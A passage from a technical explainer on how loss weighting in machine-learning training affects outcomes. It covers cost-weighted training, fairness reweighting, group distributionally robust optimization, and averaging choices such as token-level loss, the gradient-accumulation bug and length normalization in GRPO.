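| Infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
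| All X-ray classes made to count equally | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

In every row except infiltration, the worst of the five adjusted runs had a lower weighted loss than the best of the five weighted runs. The advantage is smaller in utility, which credits each correct final decision in proportion to its class's weight. The utility advantage is nearly 6% for pneumonia, but two of the diseases show no difference. Both methods used the same standard training settings, so weighted training might do better with settings tuned for it.

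Both methods did best on pneumonia within the first ten epochs, so those results don't come from loss weights losing their effect once a model fits all its training data.

### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating a loss function's effect on choosing from its effect on learning. Choosing is deciding what to output given what the model can already tell about an image, and learning is getting better at telling images apart. They call the amount by which the loss would fall if the model learned more its "incentive" to learn. A weight of 99 on pneumonia leads to the right choices, but it can shrink that incentive.

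Suppose a model can't at first tell apart two equally common classes, positive and negative. It then learns a visual sign that divides the images into two halves, one with 80% positives and the other with 20%. Without weights, the log loss falls by 0.19, from 0.69 to 0.50. With weights of 1.98 on positives and 0.02 on negatives, a ratio of 99 to 1, the best output before learning the sign is a 99% probability of positive for every image. Afterwards it is 99.7% for one half and 96.1% for the other. The weighted loss falls by only 0.008, from 0.056 to 0.048, because learning the sign barely changes the outputs.

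The researchers argue that multiplying both weights by a larger number wouldn't solve this, because developers would have to shrink the training steps to match.

This explanation is plausible, but less certain for pneumonia than for the invented example. Autor and colleagues note that the weights increase the incentive to learn in the two-class case when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Pneumonia appears in only 0.3% of their training images, so its probability should be close to 0 for most images.

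Noise could also be part of the explanation. With 99 to 1 weights on a class that rare, the roughly 64,000 training X-rays have an effective sample size of about 3,500. Infiltration is the most common of the four diseases, so the weights reduce its effective sample size the least, and adjusting afterwards also had the smallest advantage for it. But four diseases are too few to establish a pattern.

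The researchers consider a similar statistical explanation but object that, if it were right, unweighted training should win even without any adjustment, whereas its unadjusted predictions did worse than weighted training. But those predictions are fitted to the unweighted loss and scored on a weighted one, so they could do worse even if the model had learned more about the images. The experiments don't separate the effect of noise from that of weaker incentives.

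In 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* similarly recommended that developers using two older families of methods train on the data as given and apply costs to the resulting probabilities. This also lets a hospital change the cost it assigns to a missed case without retraining the model. *Misaligned by Design* adds the claim that weighted training can do worse even on its own weighted objective. The effect may also depend on the number of classes, since three of the same researchers earlier found only a small effect when a model had to separate pneumonia from everything else.

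*Thumb on the Scale* (2025) instead compares weighted training to unweighted training with no later adjustment. It studies models in which developers refit only the last layer, and looks at the error on whichever class has the higher error. It finds that weighting helps considerably when the classes overlap moderately, but does harm when they are far apart. Developers who can't adjust predictions after training may therefore still do better with weights.

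### When adjusting afterwards doesn't work

The adjustment needs calibrated probabilities, which means that about 2% of the cases given a 2% chance of pneumonia should have it. Large weights magnify small errors in calibration. If the true chance is 1% and the model predicts 2%, the adjusted figure is 67% instead of 50%. When a model ranks cases correctly but its probabilities are wrong, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* suggests testing different cutoffs on data to find a suitable one.

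The adjustment also has no effect when the weight depends only on the input and not on the answer. For example, a developer may want errors on Icelandic sentences to count ten times as much as errors on English ones. Every possible translation of a given sentence then has the same weight, so the weight cancels out. If a small model has used most of its capacity on English, no later adjustment can give it the Icelandic it didn't learn. The developer has to use weights during training, collect more Icelandic text or train a larger model.

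Other systems produce no suitable probability. A language model that summarizes a contract gives a probability for each token, but not for the summary omitting an important clause. A developer could train a separate classifier to estimate the chance of a serious omission and then apply a cost to it, but that classifier would make its own errors. Autor and colleagues limit their analysis to classification and leave out sequential decisions, fairness between groups and differences between training and use.

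### Weights that make groups look alike

Developers also use weights to make a model treat groups of people more equally. Kamiran and Calders proposed a widely used version that gives each person in the training data a weight based on their group and their outcome:

weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with the outcome) ÷ (share of people with both)

If group and outcome are unrelated in the data, every weight is 1. Otherwise, the weights make them unrelated in the weighted data without changing any labels. Each group keeps its total share of the objective, but the weighted frequencies now match an imagined population in which the outcome is equally common in every group.

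*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the groups really do differ. In one simulated population, a minority made up 20% of the total, and 13.5% of its members had a medical condition, compared with 10% of the majority, so the overall rate was 10.7%. Under the Kamiran–Calders formula, each minority member with the condition gets a weight of 10.7 ÷ 13.5, or about 0.79, while each majority member with the condition gets 1.07.

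The researchers ran 3,000 simulations of 10,000 people each. In each simulation, they trained models with and without the weights on 7,000 people and tested them on the other 3,000. With logistic regression, a standard method for predicting probabilities, the share of minority cases that the model missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the minority group. With five other kinds of classifier, the increase ranged from 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

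With the weights, the gap between the two groups' miss rates, a common measure of fairness, shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1. But about three quarters of that reduction came from missing more cases in the minority, and the rest from missing fewer in the majority.

Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points with every classifier. The logistic regression made about 154 fewer positive predictions per 10,000 members of the minority. It missed 82 more cases but raised about 72 fewer false alarms, so total errors rose by only about 10. This change would matter a great deal if a missed case were much worse than a false alarm, but it barely affects accuracy.

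The weights harm small groups most because they pull every group towards the overall rate, which the largest group mostly determines. In this example, for a logistic regression that includes group membership, the weights multiply a minority member's predicted odds by about 0.77. A predicted risk of 55% drops to about 48%, below the 50% cutoff. When the group with the higher rate was the majority instead, its miss rate rose by only 2 points.

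The same weights cut the miss rate by about 11 percentage points for a minority with a lower rate of the condition, so the simulation doesn't show that the weights are harmful in general. The effect sizes it estimated also may not carry over to real data. It split people into only two groups and used a single cutoff of 50%, which treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. Nothing in the simulated data distinguished the groups apart from group membership itself, whereas real medical models often leave out race and pick up group differences through other variables. Ionescu and colleagues also did not compare the weights with alternatives, such as setting a separate cutoff for each group to equalize the miss rates.

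The most important assumption is that the recorded outcomes were accurate. Ionescu and colleagues discuss postpartum depression, which doctors in the United States are less likely to screen for or treat in women from racial and ethnic minorities. If many of these women's cases go unrecorded, a group's recorded rate can be lower than its true rate, and the weights then move the model in the right direction.

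Suppose the minority's true rate is 13.5%, but its records include only half of the cases, so its recorded rate is 6.75%. If the majority's rate is still 10%, the overall recorded rate is 9.35%. The weights raise the minority's rate in the training data to 9.35%, which is closer to 13.5% but still well below it. A minority whose true rate was 6.75% would produce the same records and receive the same weights, even though its recorded rate needed no correction. Distinguishing the two situations requires evidence from outside the training data, such as a study that screens everyone.

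## What does group distributionally robust optimization put in place of frequency?

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the highest group risk instead of giving each group a fixed weight. The groups' shares of the data don't appear in this objective. In the two-model example, ERM selected model 1 when group B made up 5% of the data. Group DRO selects model 2, because its highest group risk is 0.20, compared with 1.00 for model 1. This choice is the same whether B makes up half of the data or a thousandth of it.

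The rule can increase the majority's loss substantially. A third model with a loss of 0.19 on both groups would rank above model 2 under this rule, because its highest group risk is slightly lower. With the 95-to-5 split, choosing it would raise the average loss from 0.1525 to 0.19 while lowering the minority's loss by only 0.01.

### Why the maximum falls on one group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, assume that people may use a model on any mixture of the groups, and look for the model that does best on its worst mixture. The objective is to choose the model that minimizes

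the maximum over *q* of (*q*₁ × R₁ + *q*₂ × R₂ + … + *q*ₘ × Rₘ)

where R₁ to Rₘ are the group risks, and the weights *q* can't be negative and must add up to 1.

Suppose three groups have risks of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Moving weight from either of the first two groups to the third raises the weighted average, so the worst mixture puts all the weight on the third group. The maximum weighted average over all mixtures is therefore the highest group risk.

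At the solution, two or more groups often tie for the highest risk, because lowering one group's risk usually raises another's until the two are equal. The earlier model, for example, can output only one number, and the right output is 10 for group A and 20 for group B. ERM's output depends on the groups' shares of the training data, but group DRO outputs 15 whatever the shares are, because both groups then have a squared error of 25 and any other output would raise one group's error above that.

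### How training finds the weights

Training can't simply work on the worst group until it improves, because which group is worst keeps changing. Sagawa and colleagues therefore adjust the group weights and the model together, starting from some initial weights and repeating four steps:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by *e* to the power of (step size × loss on the example).
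3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the example, in proportion to the group's new weight.

In practice, training uses small batches of examples instead of single ones. The second step is called exponentiated gradient ascent because a group's loss equals the rate at which the objective rises with that group's weight.

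Suppose groups A and B start with equal weights, their losses are 0.2 and 1.0, and the step size for the weights is 0.5. A round of one update for each group multiplies A's weight by about 1.11 and B's by about 1.65, which raises B's share of the total weight from 50% to about 60%. If the losses stayed the same, B's share would reach about 98% after ten rounds. But the larger steps on B should also lower its loss, and if that loss falls below A's, weight starts to move back to A.

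Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, use the same kind of update but start each group's weight at its share of the data, so frequency sets only the starting weights. With A starting at 95%, B at 5% and the losses above, B's weight would overtake A's after eight rounds.

An older version of group DRO picked the group with the highest average loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found was sometimes unstable. For their own version, they prove a limit on the error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* after *T* steps, so halving the limit takes four times as many steps. The limit also grows with the number of groups. The proof requires a convex loss, roughly one whose surface is a single bowl. Neural networks don't meet this condition, but the method worked on the ones they tried and changed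 the training time by less than 5%.

### Birds, hair colour and negation

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks in which a misleading clue usually gives the right answer. For the Waterbirds dataset, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, so a model can do well on average by looking at the background. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the misleading clue is gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue for contradiction.

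Each combination of a clue and a right answer formed a group:

| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | Sentences that follow and contain a negation | 1,521 | 0.7% |

Standard pretrained networks, ResNet50 for images and BERT for text, were first trained until they fitted almost every example. ERM then reached average test accuracies of 97.3%, 94.8% and 82.5% on the three datasets, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst on, was only 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%.

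Group DRO made no difference on CelebA and added less than one percentage point on MultiNLI. As with fixed weights, little is left to correct once a model fits every training example. The researchers describe the two methods as performing similarly in this setting, but on Waterbirds group DRO raised worst-group accuracy substantially, to 76.9%.

The next experiments kept the models from fitting the training data perfectly. With an L2 penalty 10,000 times the usual strength, ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 21.3%, while group DRO's rose to 84.6%. Stopping after one pass through the data had a similar effect, with 6.7% for ERM and 86.0% for group DRO. Under ERM, a model that can't fit every training example makes its errors in the rare groups. Stronger L2 penalties didn't help BERT on MultiNLI, but stopping early did.

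Even with the strong penalty, the smallest Waterbirds group had a training accuracy 15.4 points above its test accuracy, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a constant divided by the square root of the group's size to each group's training loss. With a constant of 2, this adds about 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for a group of 3,500. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. The objective therefore depends on group size again, but now smaller groups get more influence on training. A constant of 4 was too large and worsened performance on the larger groups.

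### Group DRO or simple upweighting?

Developers could instead sample every group equally often, which is a form of fixed importance reweighting. Sagawa and colleagues compared this "upweighting" with ERM and group DRO, tuning the regularization and the stopping point for each method. These are the worst-group accuracies, with average accuracies in parentheses:

| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
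|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

On the two image datasets, most of the gain over ERM comes from upweighting alone. Group DRO's further advantage is about twice its standard error on Waterbirds and one and a half times on CelebA. The reported uncertainty reflects only the limited number of test examples, not variation between training runs. Group DRO also had an extra setting to tune, the constant in the size adjustment.

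The advantage on MultiNLI is much clearer, at about six standard errors. Equal sampling raises the smallest group from 0.7% of the training examples to a sixth, about 23 times its original share. The researchers suspect that this gave the rare group too much emphasis at the expense of the others. Group DRO can avoid that by lowering a group's weight once its loss falls.

All three methods relied on validation data with group labels, because the researchers selected each model by its worst-group accuracy on those data. In the Waterbirds validation set, they also showed each kind of bird equally often on land and water backgrounds. They warn that tuning would be harder and noisier if the validation data were as skewed as the training data.

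Idrissi and colleagues (2021) re-examined such comparisons in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* and found that balancing the classes or groups did about as well as more elaborate methods. Group DRO is therefore not a clear improvement over balancing on benchmarks of this kind, though both do much better than ERM.

### When a fixed weighting gives the same model

Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex and some technical conditions hold, the group DRO solution also minimizes the average loss under some fixed weighting of the groups. In the one-number example, that weighting gives each group half of the total weight and produces an output of 15. Finding the right weights generally requires solving the group DRO problem first, so choosing equal weights in advance is only a guess.

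Without convexity, there may be no such weighting. The researchers give a counterexample with two data points in which group DRO has a highest loss of 0.6 and every weighted average leads to a highest loss of 1.0. Three candidate models are enough to show how this can happen:

| | Loss on point 1 | Loss on point 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist in point 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Specialist in point 2 | 1.0 | 0 |
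| Compromise | 0.6 | 0.6 |

For any weights, at least one of the specialists has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, while the compromise always has 0.6. Minimizing a weighted average would therefore never select the compromise, although it has the lowest maximum loss. If its losses were 0.4, minimizing the average with equal weights would select it. The result doesn't establish how often real networks resemble the counterexample.

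### Who draws the groups

Under group DRO, splitting one group in two can change which model is best, so choosing the groups is part of choosing the objective. ERM gives the same model however the data is grouped.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of younger women, older women, younger men and older men, and a model's average losses on them are 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Women and men both have an average loss of 0.2, and so do younger and older people. The highest group risk would be 0.2 if the developers listed only women, men, younger people and older people as groups, but 0.3 if they listed the four combinations of age and sex.

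In *Fairness with Overlapping Groups*, Yang, Cisse and Koyejo (2020) prove that, for a broad class of fairness measures, fairness across all combinations of attributes implies fairness on each attribute, but the reverse doesn't hold. They cite Buolamwini and Gebru's (2018) finding that facial recognition software did particularly badly on Black women.

The number of groups grows quickly when attributes are combined. Five yes-or-no attributes give 10 groups if each attribute counts separately, 32 if a group is a full combination of all five, and 243 if a group can use any number of them, such as "women over 60" whatever the other three are. Many of these combinations have few or no examples in a finite dataset.

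In the 2019 experiments, the researchers knew in advance which clue was misleading and used it to define the groups. They also tested less exact groups on CelebA, replacing gender with whether the person wore lipstick and adding four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling. Combined with hair colour, these made 64 groups. Training with them gave 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% for training with the exact groups and 37.8% for ERM. This is encouraging, but lipstick is closely related to gender, so the result is little evidence of how well the method works when the groups miss the relevant difference altogether.

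A small group's examples may also represent the group poorly. Konti and colleagues replace each group's loss with the highest loss over all distributions within a certain distance of that group's data. This guards against sampling error and later changes within a group, but someone has to choose that distance.

Another option is to train without predefined groups. Hashimoto and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, minimize the worst average loss over all distributions close to the training data, which protects any sufficiently large group. Sagawa and colleagues object that such a broad set of distributions can include implausible ones and make training too pessimistic. If a group can be any subset of the data, the worst group of a given size consists of the examples with the highest losses. These examples may come from a neglected minority,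 but they may also be mislabeled.

Hashimoto and colleagues relate this aim to John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls's difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged members of society. Group DRO is similar in that it ranks models by their loss on the worst-off group. But Rawls was concerned with people's overall prospects under a society's main institutions, including their income and wealth. A group with a high loss on one task need not be disadvantaged in that sense, and some groups, such as waterbirds on land, aren't groups of people.

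### Losses that no model can remove

Comparing group risks also assumes that a loss of 0.5 means the same thing in every group. Some groups have harder tasks or noisier data, so a group's loss can be high even when no model could do better on it.

Suppose that in the one-number example, the right answers for group B are scattered around 20 with a variance of 36. B's loss then can't fall below 36, and the group DRO solution moves from 15 to 16.8, where both groups have a loss of about 46. If the variance is 100 or more, the solution is 20, the best output for B alone. Group A then has a loss of 100, and B gets all the weight because of noise that training can't remove.

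The usual response is to compare groups by excess loss, which is a group's loss minus a reference model's loss on the same group. If the reference for each group is the best possible output, the noise cancels out and the solution returns to 15, however noisy B is.

*AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) applies this to preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely. Developers usually combine datasets for several tasks and count every example equally, which favours the task with the largest dataset. Counting every task equally removes the effect of size but can devote too much of the training to easy tasks.

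AutoMixAlign first trains a specialist model on each task. It then trains a single general model, giving more weight to tasks with a larger average excess loss, which is the amount by which the general model's loss exceeds the specialist's. The excess loss counts as zero on any example where the general model matches or beats the specialist, so a task stops influencing training once the general model has fully learned it.

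Corrado and colleagues tested two versions on a language model with 7 billion parameters. One multiplies the losses by the task weights, and the other samples more examples from tasks with larger weights. The table gives average benchmark scores for two combinations of tasks:

| Method | Helpfulness and coding | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 36.1 | 31.9 |
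| Every example counts equally | 35.1 | 49.4 |
| Tasks sampled equally often | 35.5 | 53.2 |
| Average of the specialists' parameters | 39.4 | 50.5 |
| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 41.8 | 53.5 |
| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 40.2 | 53.8 |

On helpfulness and coding, both ordinary ways of mixing the data left the model slightly worse than before, while both versions of AutoMixAlign improved it. On helpfulness and harmlessness, sampling the tasks equally often worked almost as well as AutoMixAlign. The baselines differ from AutoMixAlign in more than the use of excess loss, so these scores are evidence for the whole method rather than for excess loss alone.

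Excess loss depends on the choice of reference model. If a specialist has only a few examples to learn from, its loss on new cases will be high. A general model can then match it easily, so the group gets little weight even though users would still see many errors. A specialist also isn't necessarily the best possible model. On an instruction-following test, the general models in the second combination scored 44.6%, compared with 42.5% for the helpfulness specialist. DoReMi, a method for choosing the pretraining data mixture, also relies on excess loss.

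### Between the average and the maximum

Putting all the weight on the highest loss can be excessive when the losses differ only slightly. In *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ for Speech Representation Learning*, Khan, Cui and colleagues (2026) pretrained a speech model to predict codes for masked stretches of audio. The codes came from four randomly generated codebooks, and each codebook counted as a group. At one point in training with plain group DRO, the four losses were between 3.29 and 3.35, but the codebook with 3.35 had all the weight.

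To prevent this, Khan and colleagues subtract a penalty from the expression that the weights maximize. The penalty is a number λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the weights are from being equal. The best weights are then proportional to

*e* to the power of (group loss ÷ λ)

If two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.0 and λ = 1, their weights are about 31% and 69%. With λ = 0.1, the group with the higher loss gets more than 99.9%. A very large λ makes the weights nearly equal, and a very small one gives plain group DRO. If the penalty instead measured the weights' distance from the groups' shares of the data, a very large λ would give ERM.

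In a separate run with the penalty, losses between 3.41 and 3.58 led to weights between 23% and 28%. After further training on transcribed speech in five languages, the models had these average word error rates:

| Weighting of the four codebooks | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 8.9% |
| Plain group DRO | 9.1% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 8.6% |
| KL penalty, λ = 1.0 | 8.4% |
| KL penalty, λ = 1.5 | 8.6% |

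Plain group DRO did slightly worse than equal weights, while all three penalized versions did better. But every codebook covers the same recordings, so the experiment doesn't show how the penalty would affect groups of speakers, some of which might be rare in the data.

Another compromise is to let a group's size matter less than it does in an average. *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* (Khani, Raghunathan and Liang, 2019) multiplies the difference between a group's loss and the population's average loss by the group's share of the population raised to the power *k*. The measure is the largest such product over all possible groups. When *k* is 0, every group counts fully, however small it is, and when *k* is 1, a group counts in proportion to its share, although the measure is still the largest product rather than the sum.

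A low value of the measure limits how far every group can differ from the average, but the limit is looser for smaller groups. Suppose the measure is 0.02. At *k* = 1/2, a group with a 25% share can differ from the average by at most 0.04, and a group with a 1% share by at most 0.2. At *k* = 1, the limit for the 1% group is 2, which has no effect if losses range from 0 to 1.

A smaller *k* protects small groups better but requires more data. In the guarantee that Khani and colleagues prove, halving the acceptable estimation error takes 16 times as many examples at *k* = 1, 64 times as many at *k* = 1/2 and 1,024 times as many at *k* = 1/4. They also prove that at *k* = 0, which would promise equal protection to every conceivable group, no method can reliably estimate the measure from a finite sample, because there could always be a group too small to have been noticed.

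The measure describes a finished model and isn't a training rule. But at *k* = 1/2, it can't exceed the standard deviation of the losses across individuals, so training can reduce the standard deviation instead. Khani and colleagues penalized the variance of the losses when training logistic regressions to predict income, credit ratings, crime rates and reoffending. They report halving the variance with only a small increase in the average loss.

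### Difficulty as the group in reinforcement learning

Group DRO has also been used to train language models to reason. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, a model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The "group" in GRPO's name is the set of attempts at one problem.

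For group DRO, the researchers instead sort the problems into bins by difficulty. They measure difficulty by how often at least one of eight attempts at a problem is correct, using a moving average over recent training. Problems with a rate below 10% go into the lowest bin, those from 10% to 20% into the next, and so on. As the model improves, problems move to other bins.

The objective is again to minimize the highest loss over the bins. Each bin's weight grows exponentially with its loss, which is equivalent to adding a bonus for spreading the weight across bins. This bonus has the same effect as a KL penalty towards equal weights.

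The method calculates each bin's weight from its average loss instead of its total loss, which keeps common bins from dominating. A bin of 500 problems with an average loss of 0.1 has a total of 50, while a bin of 20 problems with an average of 0.5 has a total of 10. Using averages therefore favours the harder bin, even though its total is smaller. An optional adjustment also divides by the bin's share when updating the weights.

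A bin's overall influence still depends on how many problems it contains, because the method multiplies the update from each problem by its bin's weight. In this example, the smaller bin would need 25 times the weight of the larger one to make up for having fewer problems.

Panaganti and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen3 language model on about 14,100 mathematics problems. They then measured how often at least one of eight attempts was correct on a set of benchmarks:

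| Parameters | GRPO | GRPO with group DRO | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 9.7% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 13.1% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 9.0% |

In a smaller test on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, accuracy on the worst group rose from 33.9% with GRPO to 39.6%. But most of the evidence is about overall performance. Group DRO usually lowered average accuracy slightly in the 2019 experiments, whereas here it raised the overall score, probably because moving weight away from problems the model always solves does little harm.

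A separate method left the weights unchanged and varied the number of attempts per problem, keeping the average at four. Its gains were similar, at 10.6%, 10.6% and 9.2%. It gave the extra attempts mainly to bins with a noisier training signal. The researchers' analysis suggests that the best number of attempts grows with the square root of the signal's variance, so a bin with four times the variance should get twice as many. They call their study exploratory, and they report scores from the best checkpoint of each run.

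The bin with the highest loss doesn't necessarily contain the problems the model solves least often. If every attempt at a problem fails, no attempt is above average, and the only loss left is a penalty for moving away from the original model. Early in training, the weights therefore favoured problems the model sometimes solved over those it never solved. Once the 8-billion-parameter model solved most of its training problems at least sometimes, the weights shifted slightly towards the hardest remaining problems. For the smallest model, about 45% of the problems were still in the lowest bin at the end of training.

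## How do counting rules, filters and deduplication change the weights?

Importance reweighting and group DRO change the weights of groups on purpose. Developers also change them in routine steps that they rarely describe as weighting. They decide whether to average over tokens or whole texts, they discard text that looks bad, and they remove copies. Any of these steps can change a group's share several-fold.

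### Tokens or documents

A language model has a loss on every token, so developers must decide how to combine the losses from texts of different lengths. If they average over all tokens, a 10,000-token document counts 100 times as much as a 100-token one. If they average within each document first and then over documents, the two documents count equally, but each token in the short one has 100 times the weight of a token in the long one.

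A group's share of the data depends on the unit used to count it. If nine in ten documents are 100-token forum posts and the rest are 10,000-token reports, the posts make up 90% of the documents but only about 8% of the tokens.

In pretraining, developers usually join texts and cut them into sequences with the same number of tokens, so averaging over sequences gives the same result as averaging over tokens. In fine-tuning, each example is usually a prompt and an answer, and answers vary in length.

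The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares two ways of averaging loss over a pair of answers, one with 5 tokens and one with 10. Each answer has one token with a loss of 10, and every other token has a loss of 1. The book gives an average loss of 2.35 if each answer counts equally and 2.2 if each token does. Counting answers equally gives the high-loss token a weight of 1/10 in the short answer and 1/20 in the long one, while counting tokens equally gives it a weight of 1/15 in both.

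The choice between token averaging and answer averaging matters even for a model with unlimited capacity and data, because the model also has to predict the length of an answer. Suppose half of the answers to a question start with "Yes" and have 10 tokens, and the other half start with "It" and have 100 tokens. With token averaging, the best model starts with "Yes" half of the time. With answer averaging, the first token has a weight of 1/10 in the short answers and 1/100 in the long ones, so the best model starts with "Yes" about 91% of the time and produces short answers more often than they occur in the data.

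An experiment on instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on instructions and answers, fits this. *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that a mixture of averaging by token and averaging by example worked best by a small margin. One version averaged over the tokens of only 4 examples at a time and then gave 64 such sets equal weight, which is close to averaging by example. It scored 7 points lower on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers where long answers can be critical. The researchers conclude that averaging over the tokens of many examples together is critical for keeping a model's answers long.

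### An accidental change of weights

In 2024, developers found that widely used training software had been switching between these rules by accident. The cause was gradient accumulation, a way of saving memory. The software splits a large batch of examples into smaller batches, computes a gradient for each, and adds the gradients up before updating the model. This should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once.

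The software computed the average loss per token in each small batch and then averaged those averages, so a memory setting that should not have affected the objective changed it. If one small batch has 100 tokens and another has 900, each token should have a weight of 1/1,000. The faulty rule instead gives each token a weight of 1/200 in the first batch and 1/1,800 in the second, so a token in the first counts nine times as much. With one example in each small batch, the faulty rule is the same as averaging by example.

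Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) credits a developer named Zhaofeng with discovering the fault in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it in October 2024. Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, trained models on batches of 16 examples, split into 1 to 16 parts. The training loss was higher with more parts, and the loss curves matched once Unsloth removed the division by the number of tokens.

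Unsloth's proof that the faulty loss is always too high assumes that every example has the same total loss whatever its length, so short examples have a higher loss per token. If long examples had the higher loss per token, the faulty average would be too low instead. A higher reported loss doesn't prove that the model is worse, since part of the difference comes from measuring a different average. But the final parameters also differed, so the fault affected training itself.

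According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024), the fault had been in the company's Transformers library for some time. The corrected version adds up the losses over all the small batches and divides once by the total number of tokens.

The Tülu 3 project, which produced a family of openly documented language models, had already noticed that models trained with its own software did worse than models trained elsewhere, and traced most of the gap to this fault. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes switching to the sum of the token losses, without dividing, which also makes tokens in different batches count equally. With an average, a token counts for more if its batch contains little text, as *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026) points out for speech models. That paper divides by a fixed constant to avoid this. It also warns that the weights don't translate directly into changes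 to the parameters, because AdamW, a common training algorithm, adjusts its steps using past gradients.

Some software kept the fault for longer. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, report that one framework corrected it in November 2025 and two others had not done so by the time they wrote. They measured its effect by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 46,000 worked solutions. The software also had a second fault, which discarded the gradients from all but the first small batch. These are the average benchmark scores over three runs:

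| Software | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both faults | 48.3 |
| Averaging corrected | 49.1 |
| Discarded gradients corrected | 53.4 |
| Both corrected | 54.0 |

Correcting the averaging added 0.8 points on its own and 0.6 after the other correction, about as much as scores varied between runs. Discarding gradients lowered scores far more, even though discarding small batches at random leaves every group's expected share unchanged. The accidental weights probably mattered little here because all the examples were solutions to mathematics problems. They could matter more in a mixed dataset where, for example, coding answers are much longer than answers to factual questions.

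### Answer length in reinforcement learning

GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method from the previous section, also had to settle how to average over answers of different lengths. Each of a model's G answers to a problem gets an advantage, which is positive if its reward is above the average for that problem and negative if it is below. Leaving aside a limit on the size of each change and a penalty for moving away from the original model, GRPO maximizes

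(1/G) × the sum over answers of [advantage × (sum of *r* over the answer's tokens) ÷ length]

where *r* is the ratio of a token's probability under the updated model to its probability when the model wrote the answer. Raising *r* makes a token more likely. Dividing by length gives every answer the same total weight, so each token in a long answer has less.

Liu, Chen and colleagues argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that this division biases training. If two wrong answers of 500 and 5,000 tokens both have an advantage of −1, training pushes down each token of the longer answer a tenth as hard. The bias therefore favours longer answers when the model is wrong. When the model is right, it favours shorter answers, because training pushes each of their tokens up harder.

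Their version, Dr. GRPO, drops the division:

(1/G) × the sum over answers of [advantage × (sum of *r* over the answer's tokens)]

Summing over an answer's tokens without dividing by its length follows from the aim of maximizing the average reward per answer, though it may seem to favour long answers. A model's probability of writing an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum with one term per token. The gradient of the average reward contains the same sum, with no division by length.

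Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. With both methods, answers grew longer as rewards rose. With GRPO, they kept growing after the rewards had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers substantially shorter on the test problems. Liu and colleagues conclude that the averaging rule causes some of the growth in answer length, which researchers had often taken as a sign that a model was learning to reason at length.

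Liu and colleagues also checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older method whose formula does not divide by length, and found that all five did so anyway. They suspect that developers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless. Limozin and colleagues trace the gradient-accumulation fault to the same origin.

*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, changes the rule in another way. It divides by the total length of all the answers to a problem:

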